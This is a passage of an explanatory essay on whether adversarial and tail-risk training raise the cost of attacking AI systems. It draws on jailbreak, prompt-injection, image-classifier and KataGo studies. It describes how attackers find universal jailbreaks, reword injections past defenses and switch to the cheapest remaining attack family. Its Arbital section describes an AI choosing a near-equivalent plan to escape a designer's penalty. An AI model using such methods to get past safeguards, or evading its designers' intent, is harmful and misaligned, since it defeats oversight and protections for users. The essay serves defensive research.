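# Does worst-case training buy partial protection by raising attack costs?

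## What is worst-case training, and what would it mean to raise the cost of an attack?

Worst-case training refers to methods that fit a machine-learning system to its hardest or most harmful inputs instead of its typical ones. The two main branches are adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for inputs that make a model fail and trains the model on them, and tail-risk training, which minimizes the average loss over the worst fraction of cases. Developers of language models use such methods because people who want dangerous help from a model search for the rare inputs on which its ordinary training fails. No known method makes a large model resist every such attempt, so the debate is about whether the training gives partial protection. Critics say it only moves the failures to inputs nobody trained on. Defenders say it raises the cost of an attack, meaning that failures take more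 effort to find, and that this is protection even if a determined attacker eventually succeeds.

### One filter, three goals

A developer might put a filter in front of a chatbot to block one forbidden request, however a user phrases it. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which here is 1 for each phrasing the filter misses and 0 for each one it blocks. If the developer collects 10,000 phrasings and the filter misses 20, the average loss is 0.002, which looks excellent. On the worst 1% of cases, the same filter has an average loss of 0.2, because all 20 misses are among the 100 phrasings on which it does worst. An attacker needs only one phrasing that works, and the filter's loss on that phrasing is 1.

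Ordinary training lowers the first of these numbers, the expected loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $x$ for an input, $y$ for the correct answer, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of inputs and $L$ for the loss. Twenty misses in 10,000 barely change this average. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) criticizes this kind of training for accepting occasional large losses on difficult examples in return for good results on the rest.

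Tail-risk training targets the 0.2 instead. Its usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes as the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training points with the highest loss. If $\alpha$ is 1%, the filter's developer would be working on those 100 hard phrasings, while an $\alpha$ of 100% gives the ordinary average again.

Adversarial training aims at the worst input an attacker can find. The standard statement of that goal comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked on image recognition:

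$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The new symbol $\delta$ is a change the attacker makes to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker is allowed. For each input, the inner "max" picks the most damaging allowed change, and the outer "min" adjusts the model so that even those changes do little harm. The expectation still averages over starting inputs, but each input is now scored after its most damaging allowed change.

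If the loss in this formula gets close to zero, no allowed change fools the model. This guarantee is strong, but it depends entirely on $\mathcal{S}$. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker alter each pixel slightly, which defines $\mathcal{S}$ exactly. For the filter, $\mathcal{S}$ would have to contain every rewording that keeps the meaning of the request, and nobody can specify that set. Even with a well-defined set, the loss may stay far from zero. Under the strongest attacks Mądry and colleagues tried, their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy, and their network for small color photographs kept 46%.

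Training for the worst case can make a model less useful. For example, a filter that blocks every message never misses a forbidden one, but it is useless. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues argue that adversarial training overcompensates for rare events and so loses ordinary accuracy. They aim for models that withstand most, but not all, changes to an input.

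### The adversarial training loop

Average performance is easy to estimate: sample a few hundred inputs and take the mean. The worst case does not yield to sampling. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting one failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. Someone has to go looking, and adversarial training builds that search into the training itself. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used a version that is simple enough to set out in full:

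1. Start with a trained model, a set of ordinary examples and an empty pool for attacked ones.
2. Take a random subset of the ordinary examples and run an automated attack on them, searching for altered versions that the current model gets wrong. Add the results to the pool (200 per round in these experiments).
3. Draw a training set from both the pool and the ordinary examples (1,000 in all).
4. Train the model on that mixture, with the correct answers attached.
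5. Save a copy of the model for testing, then go back to step 2 and attack the updated model.

Step 2 is the "max" in the formula and step 4 is the "min". The ordinary examples in the mixture help keep the model from resisting attacks only by getting worse at its main task. Accuracy on unattacked data usually held steady or rose. On several tasks, including spam recognition, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds.

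However, the search in step 2 only approximates the maximum, so the bad inputs it finds may not be the worst ones. The model learns to resist whatever the chosen attack could find, and most of the disagreement about worst-case training comes from the gap between those inputs and the true worst case.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a commercial version of the loop. Atlas is a browser with an agent that reads pages and acts for the user. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction planted in something the agent reads, such as an email. OpenAI trained a second language model to invent such attacks, trained the agent to ignore the ones that worked, and shipped the result to all Atlas users.

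### Jailbreaks, safeguards and success rates

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with something its developer meant it to refuse. Someone with a long technical project needs reliable answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one is of limited use to them. Safety researchers therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks, which can be reused and work on most harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons.

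Studies differ on how many requests count as "most." *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by the research organization FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) requires a jailbreak to get answers to all eight of the paper's target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. An attack that worked on seven of eight questions would meet the first threshold but not the second, so a count of universal jailbreaks means little unless the threshold is given.

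Developers now rarely rely on the model's refusals alone. Many add a classifier safeguard, a separately trained detector that reads the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and blocks harmful exchanges. The filter in the example above is a crude classifier safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic trains a more sophisticated one. Staff write a list of rules about what is permitted and forbidden, and a language model generates example exchanges of both kinds. Software then varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. Finally, another model invents new attacks, which are added to the training data, and this step brings the method close to adversarial training.

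Any test of such a safeguard has to assume an adaptive attacker, who studies the defense and chooses an attack to suit it. Carlini and colleagues insist on testing against adaptive attackers who know how the defense works. They give very little weight to tests with standard, unmodified attacks, because those attacks were tuned to beat older defenses. An adaptive attacker facing the filter would find out what sort of phrasings its developer trained it on and try a different sort.

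Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of target requests, on which an attack makes the system fail. This rate depends heavily on how they set up the test. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the answers in several ways. One attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but on only 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing.

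The number of tries matters as much as the judge. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^{K}$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success ($p$ = 1%), the chance that at least one of 90 attempts succeeds is about 60%, even though the attack itself has not improved. Real attackers learn from one attempt to the next, so the formula is only a rough guide to what they can do.

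### What an attack costs

Attack cost is what an attacker must spend to reach a stated success rate. Researchers count it in four units.

The simplest measure of an attacker's effort is the number of queries, or messages sent to the target model. Most benchmarks ignore even this and count a success the same whether it took one query or every query allowed. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a metric that gives a success less credit the more extra queries it needed. Query counts still treat all messages alike, even though some attacks do a lot of computing between messages.

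*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures that work in compute, adding up the arithmetic operations performed by the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge. Against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, an attack that uses the model's internals to calculate a weakness needed about 400 trillion operations per request to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. An attack built on ready-made templates needed about 23 trillion, so a defender who measured only the first attack would have overestimated the compute an attacker needs by a factor of 17. The template attack also had a higher success rate in the end, reaching 94% after ten steps against 73% for the other.

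Attack costs are easiest to compare with an attacker's resources when they are measured in money. Timm and colleagues estimated that in mid-July 2026, finding a universal jailbreak by random search through combinations of known techniques cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For models where the search found none, they could give only a lower bound on the cost.

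Expert hours measure the human skill that the other units leave out. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks leading developers' safeguards to test them. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the older system to help with biological misuse, by finding and applying a publicly known weakness. Getting such help from the newer system took more than seven hours of expert work and required a new universal jailbreak.

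Both of AISI's attacks worked about equally well, so a table of success rates would have made the two systems look equally vulnerable. Ehghaghi and colleagues make the same point with two hypothetical models. One complies with a harmful request immediately, and the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. With a budget of ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both, even though the second model takes ten times as many attempts.

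Testing with a fixed number of attempts can make training look more or less effective than it is. Suppose that training cuts an attack's chance of success per attempt from 1% to 0.1%. By the formula above, the success rate over 90 attempts would fall from about 60% to about 9%, and the developer would report a great improvement. Over 5,000 attempts, it would be more than 99% both before and after training, and a critic would conclude that the training had done nothing. In both tests, the average number of attempts per success rose from 100 to 1,000. Plotting the success rate against the number of attempts shows this change, which a single percentage can't capture.

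Computer security researchers have long called the effort an attack requires its work factor. For a password, this can be calculated. There are 456,976 possible passwords of four letters, enough to stop a person typing guesses by hand, but a machine that tries a million per second can test them all in under half a second. No one can do the same calculation for a language model, because no one can list the possible attacks. Testers can measure the effort required only for the attacks they try, and an easier one may exist.

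### Prevention, cost and displacement

Arguments for worst-case training often conflate claims that need different evidence. Mądry and colleagues asked how to train a model with no inputs that fool it, "or at least so that an adversary cannot find them easily". The second goal is much weaker than the first, because it only raises the cost of an attack rather than preventing it. Critics argue that training causes displacement, meaning that it raises the cost of one attack family (a group of attacks that work in a similar way) but not the cost of the attacker's easiest remaining option.

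The claim that training prevents attacks is the easiest to refute, because one successful attack is enough. AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested by the time of their report, and few developers now promise prevention. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved", but says that its loop can "continuously raise the cost of exploitation". Ehghaghi and colleagues likewise want defenders to stop aiming for perfect robustness and instead make the cheapest attack expensive enough to deter realistic attackers.

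A lower success rate for the attack used in training can't distinguish higher cost from displacement, because both predict it. A test can distinguish them by fixing a success rate and a unit of cost, allowing adaptive attackers to use any family of attack, and comparing the lowest cost of reaching that success rate before and after training. If that lowest cost has risen, the training has provided protection, but if the cost has risen only for the family used in training, the failures have moved to other families.

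Even the scoring of such a test can go wrong. Ten attacks might each beat a defense on a different tenth of the inputs. A tester who reports only the strongest attack will record a 10% success rate, although an attacker with all ten can succeed on every input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends taking the best attack for each input and averaging over those.

Transfer to attacks left out of training is also useful evidence, and the results from Howe and colleagues are mixed. Models trained against one strong attack also became harder to break with a different, weaker one, which is hard to explain as pure displacement. The larger models kept most of their resistance when the attacker's text appeared at a somewhat different place in the prompt, but no model of any size reliably did so when the text appeared at a very different place.

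Displacement is easier to establish than a higher attack cost, because one easy attack that still works after training is enough to show it. Any measured increase in attack cost is provisional, since someone may later find an easier method. AISI's increase from 10 minutes to seven hours comes fairly close to the right test, since the experts could choose their own methods. But it compares two different systems rather than one system before and after training. AISI also credits recent progress to monitoring and quicker repairs as well as safety training, so the figures reflect the whole defense and don't isolate the effect of worst-case training.

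## Why might training only move failures elsewhere?

The displacement argument runs as follows:

1. A language model accepts vastly more inputs than any training set can hold.
2. Training repairs the failures it samples, along with others that closely resemble them.
3. The attacker picks a method after the training has finished.
4. The attacker therefore switches to the cheapest method that the training missed, and pays about as much as before.

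Training can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. If a model reads text in fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{100}$ possible messages of 20 fragments, and a billion training examples would cover at most $10^{9}$ of them. This alone is weak evidence that training only moves failures elsewhere, because most of those messages are gibberish and because models generalize. A filter trained on 10,000 phrasings will also block many that were not in its training data. The argument depends on how far this generalization reaches and on what an attacker can find beyond it.

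### Where the argument comes from

An early version of this argument concerned an AI's own choices, not an outside attacker. In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a system that searches for the best way to meet some criterion and settles on a plan its designers dislike. They add a penalty meant to rule out that plan and everything like it. The system may then choose the most similar plan that escapes the penalty. For example, if the designers want the system to make people happy but forbid it to administer heroin, it will very likely find another chemical that does much the same thing.

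Yudkowsky expects this pattern only when something is searching and will try the next option if one is blocked, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the near neighbors of the forbidden option, and the designers lack a complete definition of what they want. Tic-tac-toe doesn't qualify, because anyone can check all nine squares and see that no other square works like the center. Commercial law does qualify, since businesses often respond to a ban on a profitable practice by adopting a similar one that barely complies. An attacker facing a newly trained model is in much the same position.

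Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, explained why a language model's training would leave such neighbors unprotected. Developers first train a model on a vast and varied body of text, which gives it its abilities. They then train it to refuse harmful requests, using far fewer and less varied examples. The model may therefore answer a harmful request in a form that it understands but that its safety training never covered. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization. They also describe a second weakness, competing objectives, in which a model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse.

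Wei and colleagues tested the idea by designing attacks around both weaknesses and trying them on leading models of spring 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Both had gone through extensive safety training, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered forbidden requests 82% less often than its predecessor. The attacks still succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 that came from the developers' own adversarial testing. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and that making models larger could widen the gap between the two unless safety training also broadens.

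These results showed that gaps remained after training. Wei and colleagues did not measure how much effort it took to find a working attack, or whether that effort had increased since the previous round of training, so the results did not show that training only moved failures elsewhere.

Automated tests show most clearly how attackers benefit from going last. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, uses a program that keeps rewording malicious instructions until they get past the deployed defense. A developer could train the defense on those rewordings, but the program would then search in the same way for rewordings that get past the new version.

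### The cheapest route sets the price

Let $c_i$ be the cost of reaching a stated success rate with attack family $i$. An attacker who is free to use any family pays

$$c_{\min}=\min_i c_i$$

Suppose that training raises the cost of family $j$ from $c_j$ to $c_j'$ and leaves the others alone. The attacker now pays

$$c_{\min}'=\min\Big(c_j',\;\min_{i\neq j}c_i\Big)$$

If family $j$ was not the easiest attack, training against it leaves the minimum effort for a successful attack unchanged. If it was the easiest, that minimum can rise only to the effort required by the next easiest family, however large $c_j'$ becomes.

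Suppose three attack families, A, B and C, cost $100, $150 and $8,000, and training makes any family it covers 100 times more expensive.

| Training covers | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 150 | 8,000 | 100 |
| B only | 100 | 15,000 | 8,000 | 100 |
| A only | 10,000 | 150 | 8,000 | 150 |
| A only, but B also becomes 10 times dearer | 10,000 | 1,500 | 8,000 | 1,500 |
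| A and B | 10,000 | 15,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

Training against B alone doesn't raise the attack cost. Training against A alone would look very successful to a tester who tried only A, but it raises the cost by just 50%. Training against both multiplies the cost by 80. Even partial transfer from A to B helps a lot, multiplying the cost by 15 without any training on B.

Under the formula, training could also do harm. If training against A somehow lowered the cost of C to 60 dollars, the attacker would pay less than before.

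### Image classifiers and a choice of attacks

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested the argument on image classifiers, where researchers can define each attack family exactly. They trained classifiers against one kind of alteration, then let the attacker choose between that kind and another for each image. One kind changes every pixel slightly. Another limits the total change, so the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels. A third rotates the picture by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to three pixels.

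On CIFAR10, a standard set of small color photographs, a model trained against slight changes to every pixel classified 71.0% of test images correctly under that attack. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could also use concentrated changes, and to 8.7% when the added option was rotation. Training against both attacks in each pair raised those figures to 61.1% and 65.7%. Broader training therefore recovered most of the loss, though it did slightly worse on each attack than a model trained only against that attack.

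The choice of training attack also mattered. A model trained only against concentrated changes kept 53.1% accuracy when the attacker could use either those changes or slight changes to every pixel. Training against one type of change also made the other type harder to exploit.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that some conflicts between attacks are unavoidable, at least in an artificial task. The task is to guess a label $y$, which is +1 or −1, from $d+1$ measurements. The measurement $x_0$ usually equals $y$. Each of the others gives only a faint hint:

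$$x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1),\qquad \eta=\alpha/\sqrt{d}$$

That is, each hint follows a bell curve centered slightly to the correct side of zero, with $\alpha$ a constant, so the hints are useful only when many are combined. An attacker who shifts every measurement by $2\eta$ makes the hints point to the wrong answer but barely moves $x_0$. An attacker who applies a total change of 2 to $x_0$ alone flips it and leaves the hints intact. The concentrated attack therefore defeats a classifier that relies on $x_0$, and the spread-out attack defeats one that relies on the hints. Every classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh caution that real data are far more complex than this task, and the conflict they measured on photographs was much milder.

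Attackers can also mix different types of attack. A mixture of rotation and slight pixel changes cut the accuracy of the model trained against both from 65.7% to 56.0%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to language models by combining techniques that a model can resist individually.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) later tested 16 defended models against a wider range of attacks, with nine kinds at 20 strengths each. It scored each model's accuracy as a percentage of what a small network achieved when trained directly on the attack in question. The best average score was 67.76, but the best score on a model's worst attack was 3.30, and every model did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. The test was severe, since even the leading models were trained on no more than 12% of the 180 attacks. One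 training method produced the harmful case described above. Longer training raised its average score but lowered its worst-case score, because the model became weaker against elastic distortions of the image.

How badly a model fails under unfamiliar attacks depends partly on the training method. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR10 model against one kind of pixel change. The model classified 69.7% of images correctly under that attack, but only 2.08% under an unfamiliar attack that slightly moves pixels around. They then added a training penalty for when an attack pushed the model's raw output scores far from their usual values. This raised accuracy under the unfamiliar attack to 48.23% and barely changed accuracy under the familiar one, which was 69.8%. However, it also doubled the training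 time and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.2% to 89.4%.

The method rests on a theorem that if neither of two attacks can change a model's outputs much, the model's losses under the two attacks can't differ by much. But a developer can apply the penalty only to known attacks, so the theorem gives no guarantee against new ones. When the researchers tried twelve kinds of attack, with a weaker penalty, the share of images that survived all twelve rose only from 0.1% to 5.9%, and no variant they tried got above 8.4%. The penalty made several of the attacks much harder, but it would have barely hindered an attacker who could choose among all twelve.

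Training against a new attack can also weaken protection against an earlier one. When Dai and colleagues retrained their original model on the pixel-moving attack alone, its accuracy under the first attack dropped from 69.7% to 45.5%. With the penalty, it dropped by less than eight points. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) still lists such conflicts as a problem, along with the growing amount of computation needed to train against many kinds of attack.

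All of these image studies set a fixed limit on how much the attacker may alter a picture and then report accuracy. They can show that an easy attack still works after training, but they don't measure the resources attackers use.

### What new attacks cost in Go

Research on the board game Go measures how much effort attacks take. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when the research began, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained purely to beat KataGo, which play Go badly but exploit its weaknesses. The best one won 97% of its games against KataGo using the "cyclic" attack, which works because KataGo evaluates ring-shaped groups of stones poorly.

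Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then examined whether training could fix this. Go should favor the defender, because each turn offers a limited set of moves and resisting attacks doesn't in principle conflict with playing well. One of their measures of robustness, a version of the minimum-cost formula, is the least computation needed to train an opponent that wins a stated share of games, by any possible method. Because no one can test every method, the computation used in any successful attack is only an upper limit on this minimum.

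The table gives their training compute in GPU-days, each equal to one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day. Most new opponents began as copies of older ones, so the extra compute covers only the new training, while the total also includes the earlier training. Win rates depend on how many steps of search KataGo performs before each move, since more search makes it stronger.

| Target | Opponent | Extra cost | Total cost | Opponent's win rate |
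|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original cyclic attack | 2,223 | 2,223 | 97% at 4,096 steps |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Second cyclic attack | 1,098 | 4,476 | 65% at 4,096 steps |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | about 1,700 | about 1,860 | 91% at 512 steps |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Third cyclic attack | 293 | 3,671 | 75% at 4,096 steps |
| KataGo after nine training rounds | Ninth-round opponent | 1,005 | 7,337 | 59% at 4,096 steps |
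| KataGo after nine training rounds | Newcomer from an early copy | about 1,240 | 1,401 | 81% at 512 steps, 4% at 4,096 |
| KataGo after nine training rounds | Newcomer from the original attack | 211 | 2,434 | 91% at 512 steps, 5% at 4,096 |

KataGo's developer built the defense in the 2023 and 2024 versions. From December 2022, a small fraction of the program's practice games started from positions typical of the cyclic attack, and the original opponent stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then trained two opponents that beat the December 2023 version. One used a second cyclic attack, and the other exploited an unrelated error in which KataGo gives stones away. The developer added positions from both to the practice games, and their win rates fell from 65% to 3% and from 91% to 0%. The next successful attack took 293 GPU-days of extra training, about a quarter of what the second cyclic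 attack had needed.

The replacement attack took less compute than the one it replaced, which would be displacement at its worst if the newer KataGo were easier to beat. Tseng and colleagues do not think it was. They suspect that the earlier run took more compute because of a slow training schedule and an unlucky choice of strategy.

Their own defense repeated adversarial training for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest opponent, and then the opponent trained against the improved KataGo. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the opponents took 5,114, so finding new attacks took far more compute than learning to resist known ones. The final version lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had trained on, but it lost 59% to the ninth-round opponent. It had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing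 66% of its games to the undefended program it started from.

How much more compute an attack needs after the training depends on whether the attacker already has the earlier opponents. An attacker starting from nothing originally needed 2,223 GPU-days in total to get an opponent that wins most games at 4,096 steps. That rose to 3,671 GPU-days against the May 2024 version and 7,337 against the nine-round version, or about 1.7 and 3.3 times as much. These ratios are rough because the original opponent won far more than half its games. An attacker who already had the earlier opponents went from needing no additional compute to needing 293 GPU-days.

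How well the defense holds also depends on how much search KataGo does. Both new attackers trained without access to the intermediate versions of the nine-round program. They beat it easily when it searched 512 steps, and one was winning 60% of games at 256 steps after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attack had succeeded against the undefended program. At 4,096 steps, both almost always lost, and their training stopped making progress. That plateau is weak evidence of safety, because the original attack had also made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly began to work.

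*Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, the researchers' own summary of the project, reports that new attacks on the defended programs were harder to find and took more computation than attacks on the undefended one.

### Do cheap routes run out?

If training forces an attacker to switch from a 100-dollar route to an 8,000-dollar one, it has moved the failure elsewhere, but it has also made the attack 80 times more expensive. Moving the failure defeats the purpose of training only if the next route costs about the same as the last. The short form of the argument leaves out a premise it needs, which is that cheap routes never run out, or at least that the developer's budget runs out first.

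If the attack families are ordered by cost, $c_{(1)}\le c_{(2)}\le c_{(3)}\le\cdots$, and training closes off the $k$ cheapest, the attacker's cost becomes $c_{(k+1)}$. If each family costs 20% more than the one before, closing the ten cheapest multiplies the attacker's cost by $1.2^{10}$, or about six. If each costs only 1% more, closing ten raises it by about 10%. Attack costs can therefore rise steeply even when the supply of attacks is endless. Yudkowsky's point about rich domains implies that neighboring attacks exist, but it doesn't establish how much it costs to find them.

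A commenter in the online discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities for KataGo. Either it had one or two bugs that adversarial training could fix, or it had "a huge field of miscalibrations" and someone could always train a new opponent to exploit another. The results so far are closer to the second possibility, since Tseng and colleagues still found successful attacks after nine rounds of adversarial training.

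Most of those attacks, however, were cyclic. A person who knows how to beat one cyclic attack can almost certainly beat them all, so by human standards the failures had hardly moved. But KataGo learned to beat each variant and then lost to the next, because training on some variants gave it little protection against others. A developer who groups attacks into families by how similar they look could badly underestimate how many easy attacks are left.

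The Go results therefore refute the strongest form of the premise, that every new attack takes as little effort as the last, at least when KataGo searches deeply. They support a weaker form, that training makes attacks somewhat harder but the developer's budget runs out long before attackers run out of feasible attacks. The nine-round program did preserve resistance to old attacks, probably because its training data still included games from every earlier round. So developers can avoid the loss of old protection that Dai and colleagues saw in image models if they keep training on old attacks.

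How much the effort required differs between attacks is less clear for language models, because *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) found that training a model against one attacker can also protect it against others.

When the easy routes to failure seem endless, a developer can stop trying to list them. *Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends that designers specify what a system may do instead of adding to a list of what it may not. The two strongest defenses in *AutoDojo*, CaMeL and ROPE, take a similar approach. They restrict where an agent may get the details of its actions instead of trying to recognize malicious text, so an attacker gains little by rewording an instruction. Such a rule suits an agent whose tasks have identifiable sources of information, but it would be much harder to write for a chatbot that is supposed to discuss almost anything.

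## Does a tail-risk guarantee hold against someone who searches for failures?

Tail-risk training targets the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, so nobody has to list attacks. A low conditional value at risk (CVaR) provides a guarantee about rare failures, but that guarantee protects best against people who come across failures by chance. Its value against someone who searches for them depends on how far the search can depart from ordinary inputs.

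### What CVaR guarantees

The measure comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, wanted to choose portfolios that avoid large losses. Let $L$ be the loss on an input drawn from the usual distribution $P$, and let $t_\alpha$ be the threshold that the loss exceeds with probability $\alpha$. This threshold is the value at risk. It ignores how bad the losses beyond it are, whereas CVaR averages them:

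$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\mathbb{E}\big[L \mid L\ge t_\alpha\big]$$

Rockafellar and Uryasev, who label the tail by $\beta=1-\alpha$, proved that a minimization gives the same number:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_{t}\Big\{t+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-t)_+\big]\Big\}$$

Here $(L-t)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds $t$, or zero if it doesn't. With this formula, a developer can adjust $t$ and the model together, without first working out which cases are the worst. The proof assumes that losses vary continuously, but the second formula also serves as the definition for pass-fail losses.

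CVaR has an equivalent form, its dual, that describes an opponent:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[L(x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(x)\le \frac{P(x)}{\alpha}\ \text{for every } x$$

The opponent replaces the usual distribution $P$ with a worse one, $Q$, but may not make any input more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before. To see why the two forms agree, take any allowed $Q$ and any $t$:

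$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\;\le\; t+\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(L-t)_+\big]\;\le\; t+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(L-t)_+\big]$$

The expected loss under any allowed $Q$ is therefore at most the CVaR. The opponent reaches that limit by making the worst inputs $1/\alpha$ times as likely, until their total probability is 1.

The filter described earlier misses 20 of 10,000 equally likely phrasings. With $\alpha$ at 1%, the opponent can raise any phrasing's probability from 1 in 10,000 to at most 1 in 100. It must therefore spread its attempts over at least 100 phrasings, only 20 of which get through, so the expected loss is 0.2. The opponent can send the developer an unusually bad mix of the usual inputs, but it can't send the same input every time.

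### Random tries

For a pass-fail loss with failure probability $p$, the minimization formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\big(1,\;p/\alpha\big)$$

An attacker who draws $n$ inputs at random finds at least one failure with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, by the earlier formula for repeated attempts. The CVaR at level $1/n$ is an upper bound on this probability, because any given input appears among the $n$ draws with probability at most $n$ times its probability in a single draw. An attacker who uses the most damaging of the $n$ inputs therefore stays within the dual's limits for $\alpha=1/n$. The attacker's true chance of success is always at least about 63% of this bound.

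| Failure probability | CVaR at $\alpha$ = 0.1% | Chance of success in 1,000 random tries | Tries for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% | about 693 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% | about 69,300 |

If the failure probability falls by a factor of 100, an attacker who samples inputs at random must try about 100 times as many. This counts as protection when measured by the least effort needed to reach a fixed success rate, provided that attackers have no better method than sampling from the usual inputs.

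Suppose that 99% of the original failures come from awkward but ordinary phrasings, and the other 1% from one rare attack family. Training fixes every ordinary phrasing and leaves the rare family alone. The overall failure probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, as in the table, but an attacker who already used the rare family needs no more effort than before. The same improvement in CVaR can therefore mean a hundredfold rise in the effort an attack takes or no rise at all.

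Suppose only one input still fails, and its usual probability is one in a trillion. At $\alpha$ = 0.1%, the CVaR is one in a billion. A random attacker would need about 693 billion tries for an even chance of finding the input, but an attacker who can go straight to it needs only one. (One example is a model that fails only on a cue someone chose in advance.) The dual's opponent could put all its weight on that input only if $\alpha$ were one in a trillion or less, and at that level the CVaR stays at 1 until training removes the failure. The tail objective is then a worst-case objective, and the developer must again search for inputs that almost never occur.

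In practice the guarantee is weaker still, because developers estimate CVaR from a sample. If a sample of a million inputs omits the dangerous one, the opponent can't give that input any weight, since multiplying a probability of zero by $1/\alpha$ leaves it at zero. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends a family of sample-based guarantees from average losses to measures such as CVaR. These guarantees depend on new cases resembling the sampled ones, and an attacker has an incentive to choose cases that don't.

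Most attackers fall somewhere between the two extremes. Let $M$ be the largest factor by which an attacker's method raises any input's probability above its usual level. Then the chance of success in $n$ independent tries is at most

$$\min(1,\;nMp)$$

A user who finds failures only by chance has an $M$ of 1. If a better search method has an $M$ of 1,000, then 100 tries against a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 bring the bound to 1, and the developer can no longer use it to guarantee anything. The attacker may still find no failures, because the bound assumes that the method concentrates on exactly the inputs that cause them.

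### Robustness to most changes

Image classifiers show how wide the gap between chance and search can be. Robey and colleagues count an image as probabilistically robust if the classifier gets it right under at least a share $1-\rho$ of random changes:

$$\Pr_{\delta}\big[h(x+\delta)=y\big]\ge 1-\rho$$

Here $h$ is the classifier and $\delta$ is a random change within a fixed limit on each pixel. This all-or-nothing condition is hard to train on directly, so training instead minimizes an upper bound, CVaR with $\alpha=\rho$, which is the mean loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of random changes to each image.

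Their results on CIFAR10, as percentages of test images, were:

| Training | Correct when unaltered | Correct under at least 99% of random changes | Correct against a searching attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial, by Mądry and colleagues' method | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
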